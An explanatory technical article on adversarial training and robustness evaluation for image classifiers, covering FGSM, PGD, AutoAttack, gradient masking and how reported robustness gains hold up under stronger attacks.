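# Adversarial training with regularised perturbations, random starts and more attack steps: how the methods work and which gains survive strong attacks

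## Adversarial examples and the training problem

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool. In ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that it gives each training picture the right label. In adversarial training, an algorithm called an attack first alters the picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights using the altered picture and its original label. Versions of the method differ mainly in how the attack searches for the alteration, which affects how long training takes and whether the trained model withstands any attack other than the one used in training.

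### What counts as an attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label of their choosing. In the published samples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is under two of the 255 steps in a standard digital image. The direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%.

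A classifier gives an input x the label C(x), and the true label is y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and C(x′) ≠ y. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this the untargeted case; a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. A threat model defines both "close" and the attacker by stating the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

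Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the model, its weights and a full description of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives two reasons: nobody can count on keeping a defence secret, and a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but not necessarily the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) still describes this as the most common setting, because it permits the strongest attacks.

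For images, the usual limit on capability is an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and no coordinate of δ may exceed ε in size:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 8/255, an attacker may move every colour value of every pixel up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 levels at the same time. The allowed perturbations fill a box of width 2ε around the original image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for this shape from the precision of the data: an 8-bit image discards anything smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes below that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger and rests only on the assumption that a person would still see the same object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the box as a stand-in for perceptual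 similarity and leave better measures to future work. They also point out that above ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, which no classifier can tell apart.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them within the budget, and the figure means little without the name of the attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. The network's clean accuracy was 85.04%. Its robust accuracy was 56.96% under a one-step attack, 49.12% under a 20-step attack and 44.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four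 attacks. An attack finds only some of the perturbations that fool a model, so each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation in the box. The bound can be very loose in a model with gradient masking, where the gradients are a poor guide to the perturbations that fool the model.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. Current work still starts from it, for example Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*:

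min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, E for the average over pairs of input x and label y, and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for fixed weights. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that highest loss is low. A small enough inner maximum for some input guarantees that no allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify that input, whichever attack algorithm is used.

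Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of pictures, the attack produces a δ. The optimiser then treats δ as fixed, computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and updates them. The justification for this is Danskin's theorem, which shows that a gradient taken at an exact inner maximiser gives a direction that lowers the outer objective, provided the loss is continuously differentiable. Neural networks with the usual components meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

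The shape of the loss makes the exact maximiser impractical to compute. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear with a great many pieces, and its loss can have many separate peaks inside the box. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the highest peak in a box is NP-hard for some weights, which means that no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the number of input coordinates.

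Even approximate answers are hard to compute in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the smallest perturbation that fools a network of n neurons, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of its size within a factor of about ln n. The hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights either. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows under a standard complexity assumption that adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification efficient for all networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds that when a network is applied repeatedly to its own output, approximating the worst-case output is NP-hard even for networks four units wide.

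These worst-case theorems prove that hard networks exist, but leave open whether the networks people train are among them. The practical evidence is more encouraging. Mądry and colleagues started a gradient search from 100,000 random points in the box around each of a handful of test images. The peaks they found lay far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They concluded that gradient-based attacks would struggle to find a much higher loss, though they acknowledged that every run could have missed an isolated higher peak.

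The loss at any perturbation that an attack returns is no higher than the true maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce this bound by making the model robust, or by changing the loss surface so that the attack misses the damaging perturbations that remain. The second happens in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness during training with one-step attacks.

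### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest approximation treats the loss near x as linear. Let g = ∇ₓL(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: for each coordinate, the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate grows. For small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker cannot change L(x). In the sum, each δᵢ has its own term and its own limits of −ε and ε, so one can maximise the terms separately: choose δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The result is

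δ = ε·sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|, or ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the loss really is linear in the input, no perturbation in the box does better.

A linear classifier with three inputs makes the arithmetic visible. Take weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a score w·x + b, where a positive score means the correct class. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1 the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and the score changes by

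2(−0.1) + (−1)(0.1) + 0.5(−0.1) = −0.35

A perturbation in the box can lower the score by at most 0.35, which is the budget of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5. This is enough to move an input with a score of 0.3 to −0.05 and give it the wrong label, but not enough to change the label of an input with a score of 0.4. Uniform random noise from the same box changes the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

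The gap between the effects of an attack and random noise widens with the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. If every weight had the same size m, FGSM with ε = 8/255 would shift the score by about 96m, while uniform noise within the same budget would typically shift it by about 1m. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, in which thousands of changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output.

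FGSM stays exact for logistic regression, even though the loss there is curved, because the loss depends on the input only through the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The inner maximum then has a formula, and with labels y = ±1 the adversarial training loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

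This is ordinary logistic regression with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from the margin of every example.

Deep networks have no such formula. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave almost linearly over small distances, and the attack's success makes this plausible. With ε = 0.25, a maxout network (an early type of deep network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that it does not strictly hold. An input and its FGSM example lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. So on a deep network, FGSM extrapolates from the slope at a single point. Mądry and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation at small ε, where the loss is often close to linear.

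### More steps, and a general form

Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures the slope again after every small step:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α·sign ∇ₓL(x + δₜ))

The step size is α, and clip limits each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. This is the projection in PGD's name, since it returns the nearest point in the box. Implementations usually also keep the pixel values in their valid range. PGD-k takes k steps. For training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255, and Gonçalves and colleagues used ten steps of the same size. The box is 16/255 wide, so ten steps can cross it, while seven cover at most 14/255.

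de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, put the one-step attacks into a common form:

δ = ψ(η + α·sign ∇ₓL(x + η))

The attack starts at η, takes a step of size α, and applies ψ, usually clipping, to the result. When η = 0, α = ε and ψ is the identity, this is FGSM. When η is drawn uniformly from the box and ψ is clipping, it is the random-start version that *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) proposed for training.

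In the linear example, suppose the random start is η = (0.05, 0.05, −0.1) and the step size is 0.1. The step moves η to (−0.05, 0.15, −0.2), and clipping changes this to (−0.05, 0.1, −0.1). The score falls by 0.25, compared with 0.35 for plain FGSM. A clipped attack from a random start cannot beat plain FGSM on a linear loss, so any benefit it brings to training deep networks must have another source.

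The variants of adversarial training change different parts of the formula:

- **The start.** η can be zero, random, or a perturbation saved from an earlier batch or epoch (one pass through the training data).
- **The number of steps.** Feeding δ back in as the next η, k times over, with clipping each time, gives PGD-k.
- **A constraint or a penalty.** A constraint acts on the perturbation itself, through ψ. A penalty is an extra term in a loss. Inside the gradient it steers the attack; in the loss that the optimiser minimises, it shapes the model, for instance by keeping the loss surface straight enough for a one-step attack to work.

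Teymourian and colleagues group recent one-step methods in a similar way, into randomisation, regularisation and adaptive step sizes, which vary α during training.

### What an attack costs

One-step attacks attract so much effort because they need little compute. The usual unit of compute is the forward-backward pass, which computes the loss from the input and then the gradients of the loss. Ordinary training needs 1 pass per weight update. FGSM training needs 2, one for the gradient with respect to the input and one for the gradient with respect to the weights. PGD-k training needs k + 1, so PGD-10 takes 11 passes, 5.5 times as many as FGSM. A random start adds no passes because drawing noise requires no gradient.

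Passes per update are only a guide to total computation, because some passes take more computation than others and some methods need more updates. GradAlign, which penalises disagreement between gradients at nearby points, has to differentiate a gradient, and de Jorge and colleagues estimate that it takes about three times as much computation as FGSM. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured a similar ratio on CIFAR-10, with training times of 5,612 seconds for GradAlign and 1,996 for FGSM. Multi-step PGD training took 6,954 seconds. "Free" adversarial training needs only 1 pass per update because it takes both gradients from the same backward pass, but de Jorge and colleagues trained it for 96 epochs, against 30 for FGSM, to get comparable results. By their count, it therefore took 1.6 times as much computation as FGSM.

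### The standard datasets

CIFAR-10, the default benchmark, has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, but in 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel pictures taken from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually process ImageNet pictures at around 224 × 224 pixels. Perturbation budgets tend to be smaller on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues reported 43% robust accuracy there at ε = 2/255, which is not comparable with a CIFAR-10 result at ε = 8/255.

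## How robustness is tested

Any robust accuracy figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed a damaging perturbation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can work, while a single working attack refutes the defence.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked two MNIST models at ε = 0.3. The results show how much the gap between an attack's bound and the true accuracy can vary. One model came with a proof that at least 93.32% of test images were safe from every allowed perturbation. The attacks left it with 93.96% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. The other model's designers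 had reported 64.25%, which the same attacks reduced to 0%.

### How a gradient can mislead

Gradient masking explains most of the very loose bounds, and it can arise from something as trivial as the scale of a network's outputs. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities pᵢ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

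∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes.

Suppose an image has logits of 5 for the right class and 3 and 1 for two wrong ones. The right class then has a probability of 0.87, and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 leaves the label of every input unchanged, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probabilities of the wrong classes fall below 10⁻⁸⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

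Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 model, where the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. An attack on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

A model can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as it does in catastrophic overfitting.

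### The 2018 re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues studied the nine defences at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The researchers' new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model set in each defence's own paper.

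The attacks matched the way each defence spoiled the gradient:

- Some defences put a non-differentiable step, such as image denoising, in front of the classifier. The attack runs that step normally in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Since denoising returns nearly the same image, the identity function often serves.
- Randomised defences give a different gradient each time. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
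- Defences that run a long optimisation loop on the input make gradients vanish or explode. The attack rewrites the input in terms of a new variable chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, and takes gradients with respect to that variable.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255, accuracy fell to 0% for the defences of Buckman and colleagues and Dhillon and colleagues, to 5% for that of Ma and colleagues, and to 9% for that of Song and colleagues. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0% for the defences of Guo and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. An MNIST defence by Samangouei and colleagues was only partly broken and kept 55% accuracy. The Buckman, Guo and Song papers also proposed adding adversarial training, but their figures here are for the defences without it.

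The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. A variant by Na and colleagues, which reuses adversarial examples made on an earlier model, kept 15% at about half the perturbation budget.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative search is getting stuck.
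- Black-box attacks, which see only the model's outputs, beat white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more per image, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

They warned that these signs may not catch every case. A model can pass all five and still be weaker than its score.

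### The parts of AutoAttack

The 2018 attacks required expertise and had to be redesigned for each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, so they built AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Each attack deals with a weakness of plain PGD.

Auto-PGD (APGD) sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole box at once, and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The search therefore covers the box broadly at first and then concentrates on a promising region.

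AutoAttack runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss and again on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which corrects the scaling fault:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the logits 5, 3 and 1 this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it gives the same value for 500, 300 and 100. The value is positive exactly when a wrong class has a higher logit than the right one.

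Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than adapting the step size did. Average robust accuracy over 43 models was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD on cross-entropy. APGD lowered it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

The DLR attack is also targeted, with a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and it can get stuck even when it could have reached another wrong class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version for 35 of 36 models. For one model, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Part of the difference may come from computation, since the untargeted attack had five restarts and the targeted attack had nine runs, but restarts alone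 rarely lower accuracy that much.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than maximising the loss within a fixed perturbation limit. It follows the gradients of the logits, so it still has a direction to search in when the probabilities have saturated.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, based only on the model's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, FAB failed completely and the better APGD run left accuracy at 32.34%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. A gradient-free attack beating gradient-based ones is the second of the 2018 warning signs.

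In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested each of the four attacks separately on a strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2023. The table lists their results beside each attack's worst case in the 2020 tests, which is the largest number of points by which it trailed the best of the four on any model.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, 2023 network | Forward passes per image | Largest shortfall, 2020 tests |
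|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 70.36% | 378 | 89 points |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 67.78% | 649 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 68.26% | 1,299 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 70 points |
| All four together | 67.73% | 5,344 | – |

On this network, the targeted DLR attack alone came within 0.05 points of the full set of attacks. The others are included in case a model's gradients are misleading and the targeted DLR attack fails. Square Attack accounts for most of the forward passes.

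### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original paper's figure, which had taken far more computation, with 200 steps and 180 restarts. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised classifiers, seven of them by more than 10 points.

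The drops changed the ranking of methods. The PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues lost 3 points and finished at 44.04%. A later defence, originally reported at 66.9%, fell to 26.93%, turning its apparent lead of about 20 points over PGD-AT into a deficit of 17. Several other claimed improvements on PGD-AT also turned out to be less robust than PGD-AT itself. These reversals are the main reason to distrust any gain reported before 2020 that nobody has retested.

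### More steps and more restarts

Researchers often strengthen PGD evaluations by adding steps or restarts. More steps let a single search get closer to the nearest peak of the loss. A restart begins the search from another random point in the box and may reach a different peak. An image counts as robust only if every restart fails, so adding restarts can lower the robustness score but never raise it.

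In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) measured both on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained with a multi-step method that reuses perturbed images from the previous epoch.

| Attack | Total gradient steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-40, one run | 40 | 52.23% |
| PGD-200, one run | 200 | 52.13% |
| PGD-500, one run | 500 | 52.10% |
| PGD-1000, one run | 1,000 | 52.10% |
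| PGD-40, 5 restarts | 200 | 51.94% |
| PGD-40, 10 restarts | 400 | 51.86% |
| PGD-40, 20 restarts | 800 | 51.82% |

Using 25 times as many attack steps lowered the score by 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images. Restarts were more effective for the same computation, since 200 steps split into five runs succeeded on 19 more images than 200 steps in one run.

Mahdi and colleagues take the small changes as a sign that the model does not mask its gradients. This is weak evidence, because stable accuracy only shows that this particular search has converged. PGD would also give the same accuracy at 40 steps and at 1,000 on a model whose cross-entropy gradient is zero. Croce and Hein observed that the loss in PGD usually levels off after a few steps, which makes the number of steps a poor measure of an attack's strength. Changing the loss lowered accuracy further on a second network from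 *MemLoss*, trained for 70 epochs instead of 50. Its accuracy was 52.97% under PGD-40 with five restarts, 50.89% under a single PGD-40 run on a loss built from the difference between logits, and 49.79% under AutoAttack.

### The constraint-relaxation attack

AutoAttack's main drawback is that it is slow. According to Pan and colleagues, evaluating the two leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, takes 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 graphics processor. Xie et al. (2025), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation with Stronger Individual Attacks*, note that testing a model with AutoAttack often takes longer than training it.

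The constraint-relaxation (CR) attack of Pan and colleagues is much cheaper, and its new idea is to let the search leave the box for a while. The attack first runs PGD to find the most promising wrong classes and then targets them one at a time, for up to 150 steps each, in intervals of 30. With ε = 8/255 the first interval goes as follows:

1. The step size is 4/255. For ten steps the attack may change each coordinate by up to 12/255.
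2. For the next ten steps the limit is the normal 8/255.
3. For a single step the limit shrinks to 4/255. This pulls the perturbation back towards the original image and acts as a partial restart.
4. The limit returns to 8/255 for the rest of the interval.

The step size halves at each later interval, and so does the amount by which the limit widens and shrinks. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the current image to the true budget and checks whether the model misclassifies the copy, so every adversarial example it returns is within that budget.

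Pan and colleagues tested the CR attack on 105 RobustBench models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them, mostly by 0.1 to 0.2 points and in a few cases by more than 0.5. On average, it needed one thirty-eighth as many forward passes as AutoAttack and one sixteenth as many backward passes.

The small differences do not seem to be due to luck. On the 2023 network in the table of AutoAttack's parts, the CR attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed every time on 10 of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other 8.

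Letting the attack leave the box explains only part of the result. When Pan and colleagues removed only this relaxation, robust accuracy on six leading models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points, to about the same level as under AutoAttack. Much of the reduction in computation therefore probably comes from the targeted search, which stops as soon as it succeeds. The attack also relies on gradients throughout, and the models tested had already been evaluated with AutoAttack. It suits the usual adversarially trained networks, but it has no gradient-free component like Square Attack for models with masked gradients.

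### When a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Its settings suit a deterministic network with usable gradients. Testing a defence that is randomised or lacks usable gradients requires an adaptive attack, which is designed around how that defence works.

AutoAttack has a standard version for randomised defences, AutoAttack-rand. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and judged Square Attack's changes by the average output over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation undoes the attack. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack-rand to test a network whose internal units start from random states. They reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10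 without any adversarial training, and checked for masking with longer PGD runs, Square Attack and adversarial examples made on another network. They treat standard AutoAttack scores only as context, so their result does not rank above the 73.71% that the strongest CIFAR-10 model in Pan and colleagues' tests kept under standard AutoAttack.

Other mechanisms need attacks designed for them. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces a network's last layer with a rule that picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features. The centres depend partly on the original layer's guesses for the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can flip a guess and abruptly move a centre, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. Wang acknowledges that standard gradient attacks would make this defence look safer than it is. Wang therefore also tests the defended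 model on adversarial examples built on several substitute models, including the original classifier. This is the right kind of test, though an attack by independent researchers would be stronger evidence.

### Checkpoints and seeds

Two reporting choices can change a result by as much as a new method does, even with the same attack.

Evaluators must choose which version of the model to test, because robustness can fall during training, either gradually through robust overfitting or suddenly through catastrophic overfitting. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, shows a one-step training run at ε = 16/255 that collapses in the ninth epoch. The best checkpoint of such a run comes from before the collapse, so its results don't reveal the failure, while the final model's do. Both results are useful, but comparing one method's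 best checkpoint with another's last unfairly favours the first.

Reported robustness also depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. Mahdi and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD-20 on the test set, then reported its AutoAttack results on the same set. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If scores vary randomly between epochs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 will on average be about 0.9 points too high. Choosing by a weak attack also favours epochs in which gradient masking happened to make that attack less effective. Selecting on separate validation images removes the inflation, and using a stronger attack for selection reduces the bias towards gradient masking.

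The other choice is how many times to train. The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same method give different models. Habibi and colleagues trained five models and found a standard deviation of 0.76 points. With that much variation, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a 1-point lead would not show that one method is better. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.5 points, and the same lead would be fair evidence. Conventional adversarial training may vary less, but many claimed gains are under 1 point. *MemLoss*, for instance, reports that its new method leads TRADES, an established training loss, by 0.95 points on CIFAR-10, but it gives only one figure for each method and no measure of spread.

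Repeating the attack on one trained model measures only the randomness of the test. Statistical noise can also produce a gain that appears under a weaker attack but not a stronger one, which looks like a failure of the weaker attack. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two training set-ups improved robustness under a combination of FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

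### What a credible claim reports

- The dataset, the norm, the budget and the clean accuracy. Results at several budgets are better, such as the 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), because they show whether accuracy falls as it should when the attacker gets more room.
- Robust accuracy under AutoAttack or something at least as strong, with the version used and the number of test images.
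- For any PGD result, the loss, step size, steps and restarts, and the effect of increasing the last two.
- An adaptive attack on any part of the defence that is random, non-differentiable or dependent on the batch.
- Results for the final model as well as the best checkpoint, with the attack and the images used to choose it.
- The number of training runs and the spread between them.

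## Taking more steps in the training attack

PGD-AT runs a multi-step PGD attack on every training batch and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Each extra step requires another forward-backward pass. On small images at the usual perturbation budget, two steps give most of the benefit, and deciding when to stop training can matter more than adding steps.

### The PGD-AT algorithm

The trainer chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps k and a learning rate λ. For each batch of pictures x with labels y, the algorithm runs as follows:

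1. Draw δ uniformly at random from the box, so that each coordinate lies between −ε and ε.
2. Run the network forward and backward on x + δ to get the input gradient g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y).
3. Set δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g)), and trim x + δ to the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until δ has taken k steps.
5. Run the network forward and backward on the final x + δ to get the weight gradient, and set θ ← θ − λ∇_θL(θ, x + δ, y).
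6. Discard δ and take the next batch.

The weights stay fixed while the attack runs. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch, because each image is attacked again in the next epoch from a new random start. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) dropped the random start (line 1) and began from δ = 0, after finding that the random start brought no improvement on their datasets.

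### Why several steps help

Suppose a picture has a single coordinate, the budget is ε = 8, and the loss, measured relative to the unaltered picture, is

L(δ) = 4δ(ε − δ)/ε² = δ(8 − δ)/16

The slope of the loss is (4 − δ)/8, which is 0.5 at δ = 0. FGSM treats this slope as constant and takes one full step to δ = 8, where a constant slope would raise the loss by 4. The actual loss there is 0, so the model trains on a picture that is no harder than the original.

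With steps of 2, the attack first moves to δ = 2, where the loss is 0.75 and the slope is still positive. The second step takes it to the peak at δ = 4, where the loss is 1 and the slope is zero, so further steps leave δ unchanged. With steps of 3, the attack would instead alternate between δ = 3 and δ = 6, with losses of 0.94 and 0.75, and never reach the peak.

In this example the peak lies inside the box, but several steps also help when the worst perturbation is at a corner, with every coordinate at ε or −ε. Another example has two coordinates, the same budget, and the loss 2δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂/4. Both slopes are positive at the start, so FGSM goes to (8, 8), where the loss is 8. The best corner is (8, −8), with a loss of 24. PGD with steps of 2 starts in the same direction as FGSM, but the slope in δ₂ turns negative once δ₁ exceeds 4, and the attack then starts reducing δ₂. After seven steps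 it is at (8, −4) with a loss of 20, and after nine it reaches the best corner.

Real networks seem to behave more like the second example. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with a modified PGD-10 that pushed every final perturbation to a corner of the box. The network's robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD-10. FGSM training, which also uses corners, ended at 0.00% robust accuracy. So the extra steps helped mainly by finding a better combination of signs.

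### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, where the step size was 0.01 and ε was 0.3. Their MNIST network had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack.

They based their case for PGD on the search from 100,000 random starts. They found that the peaks had similar heights, that the loss levelled off after a few steps, and that along a line between two peaks it dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack based only on gradients.

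The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, since its 2020 AutoAttack result is less than two points below the 2017 figure. It failed for many of the later defences that Croce and Hein retested.

They also found that adversarial training needs a bigger network than ordinary training. A robust classifier has to give one label to the whole box around each picture, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes. They tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a network that began with two filters in its first layer and four in its second. The smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but when trained with PGD they predicted the same class for every input. Larger networks had a lower loss on adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10 they therefore made the layers of a standard residual network ten times wider.

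### How many steps are enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared training attacks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. They trained a ResNet-18 with five random seeds for each method and tested the final models with PGD-50-10 on 1,000 images. The step size was ε/2 for PGD-2 and ε/5 for PGD-10.

| Dataset and budget | FGSM (2 passes per update) | PGD-2 (3 passes) | PGD-10 (11 passes) |
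|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02% | 48.43% | 50.04% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04% | 47.28% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 14.30% | 38.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 9.92% | 33.24% |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, training with one attack step gives no robustness, while training with two gives 48% robust accuracy. Going from two steps to ten nearly quadruples the number of passes and adds 1.6 points. Clean accuracy hardly changes, at 82.15% for PGD-2 and 81.88% for PGD-10. On SVHN, the same eight extra steps add almost five points of robust accuracy.

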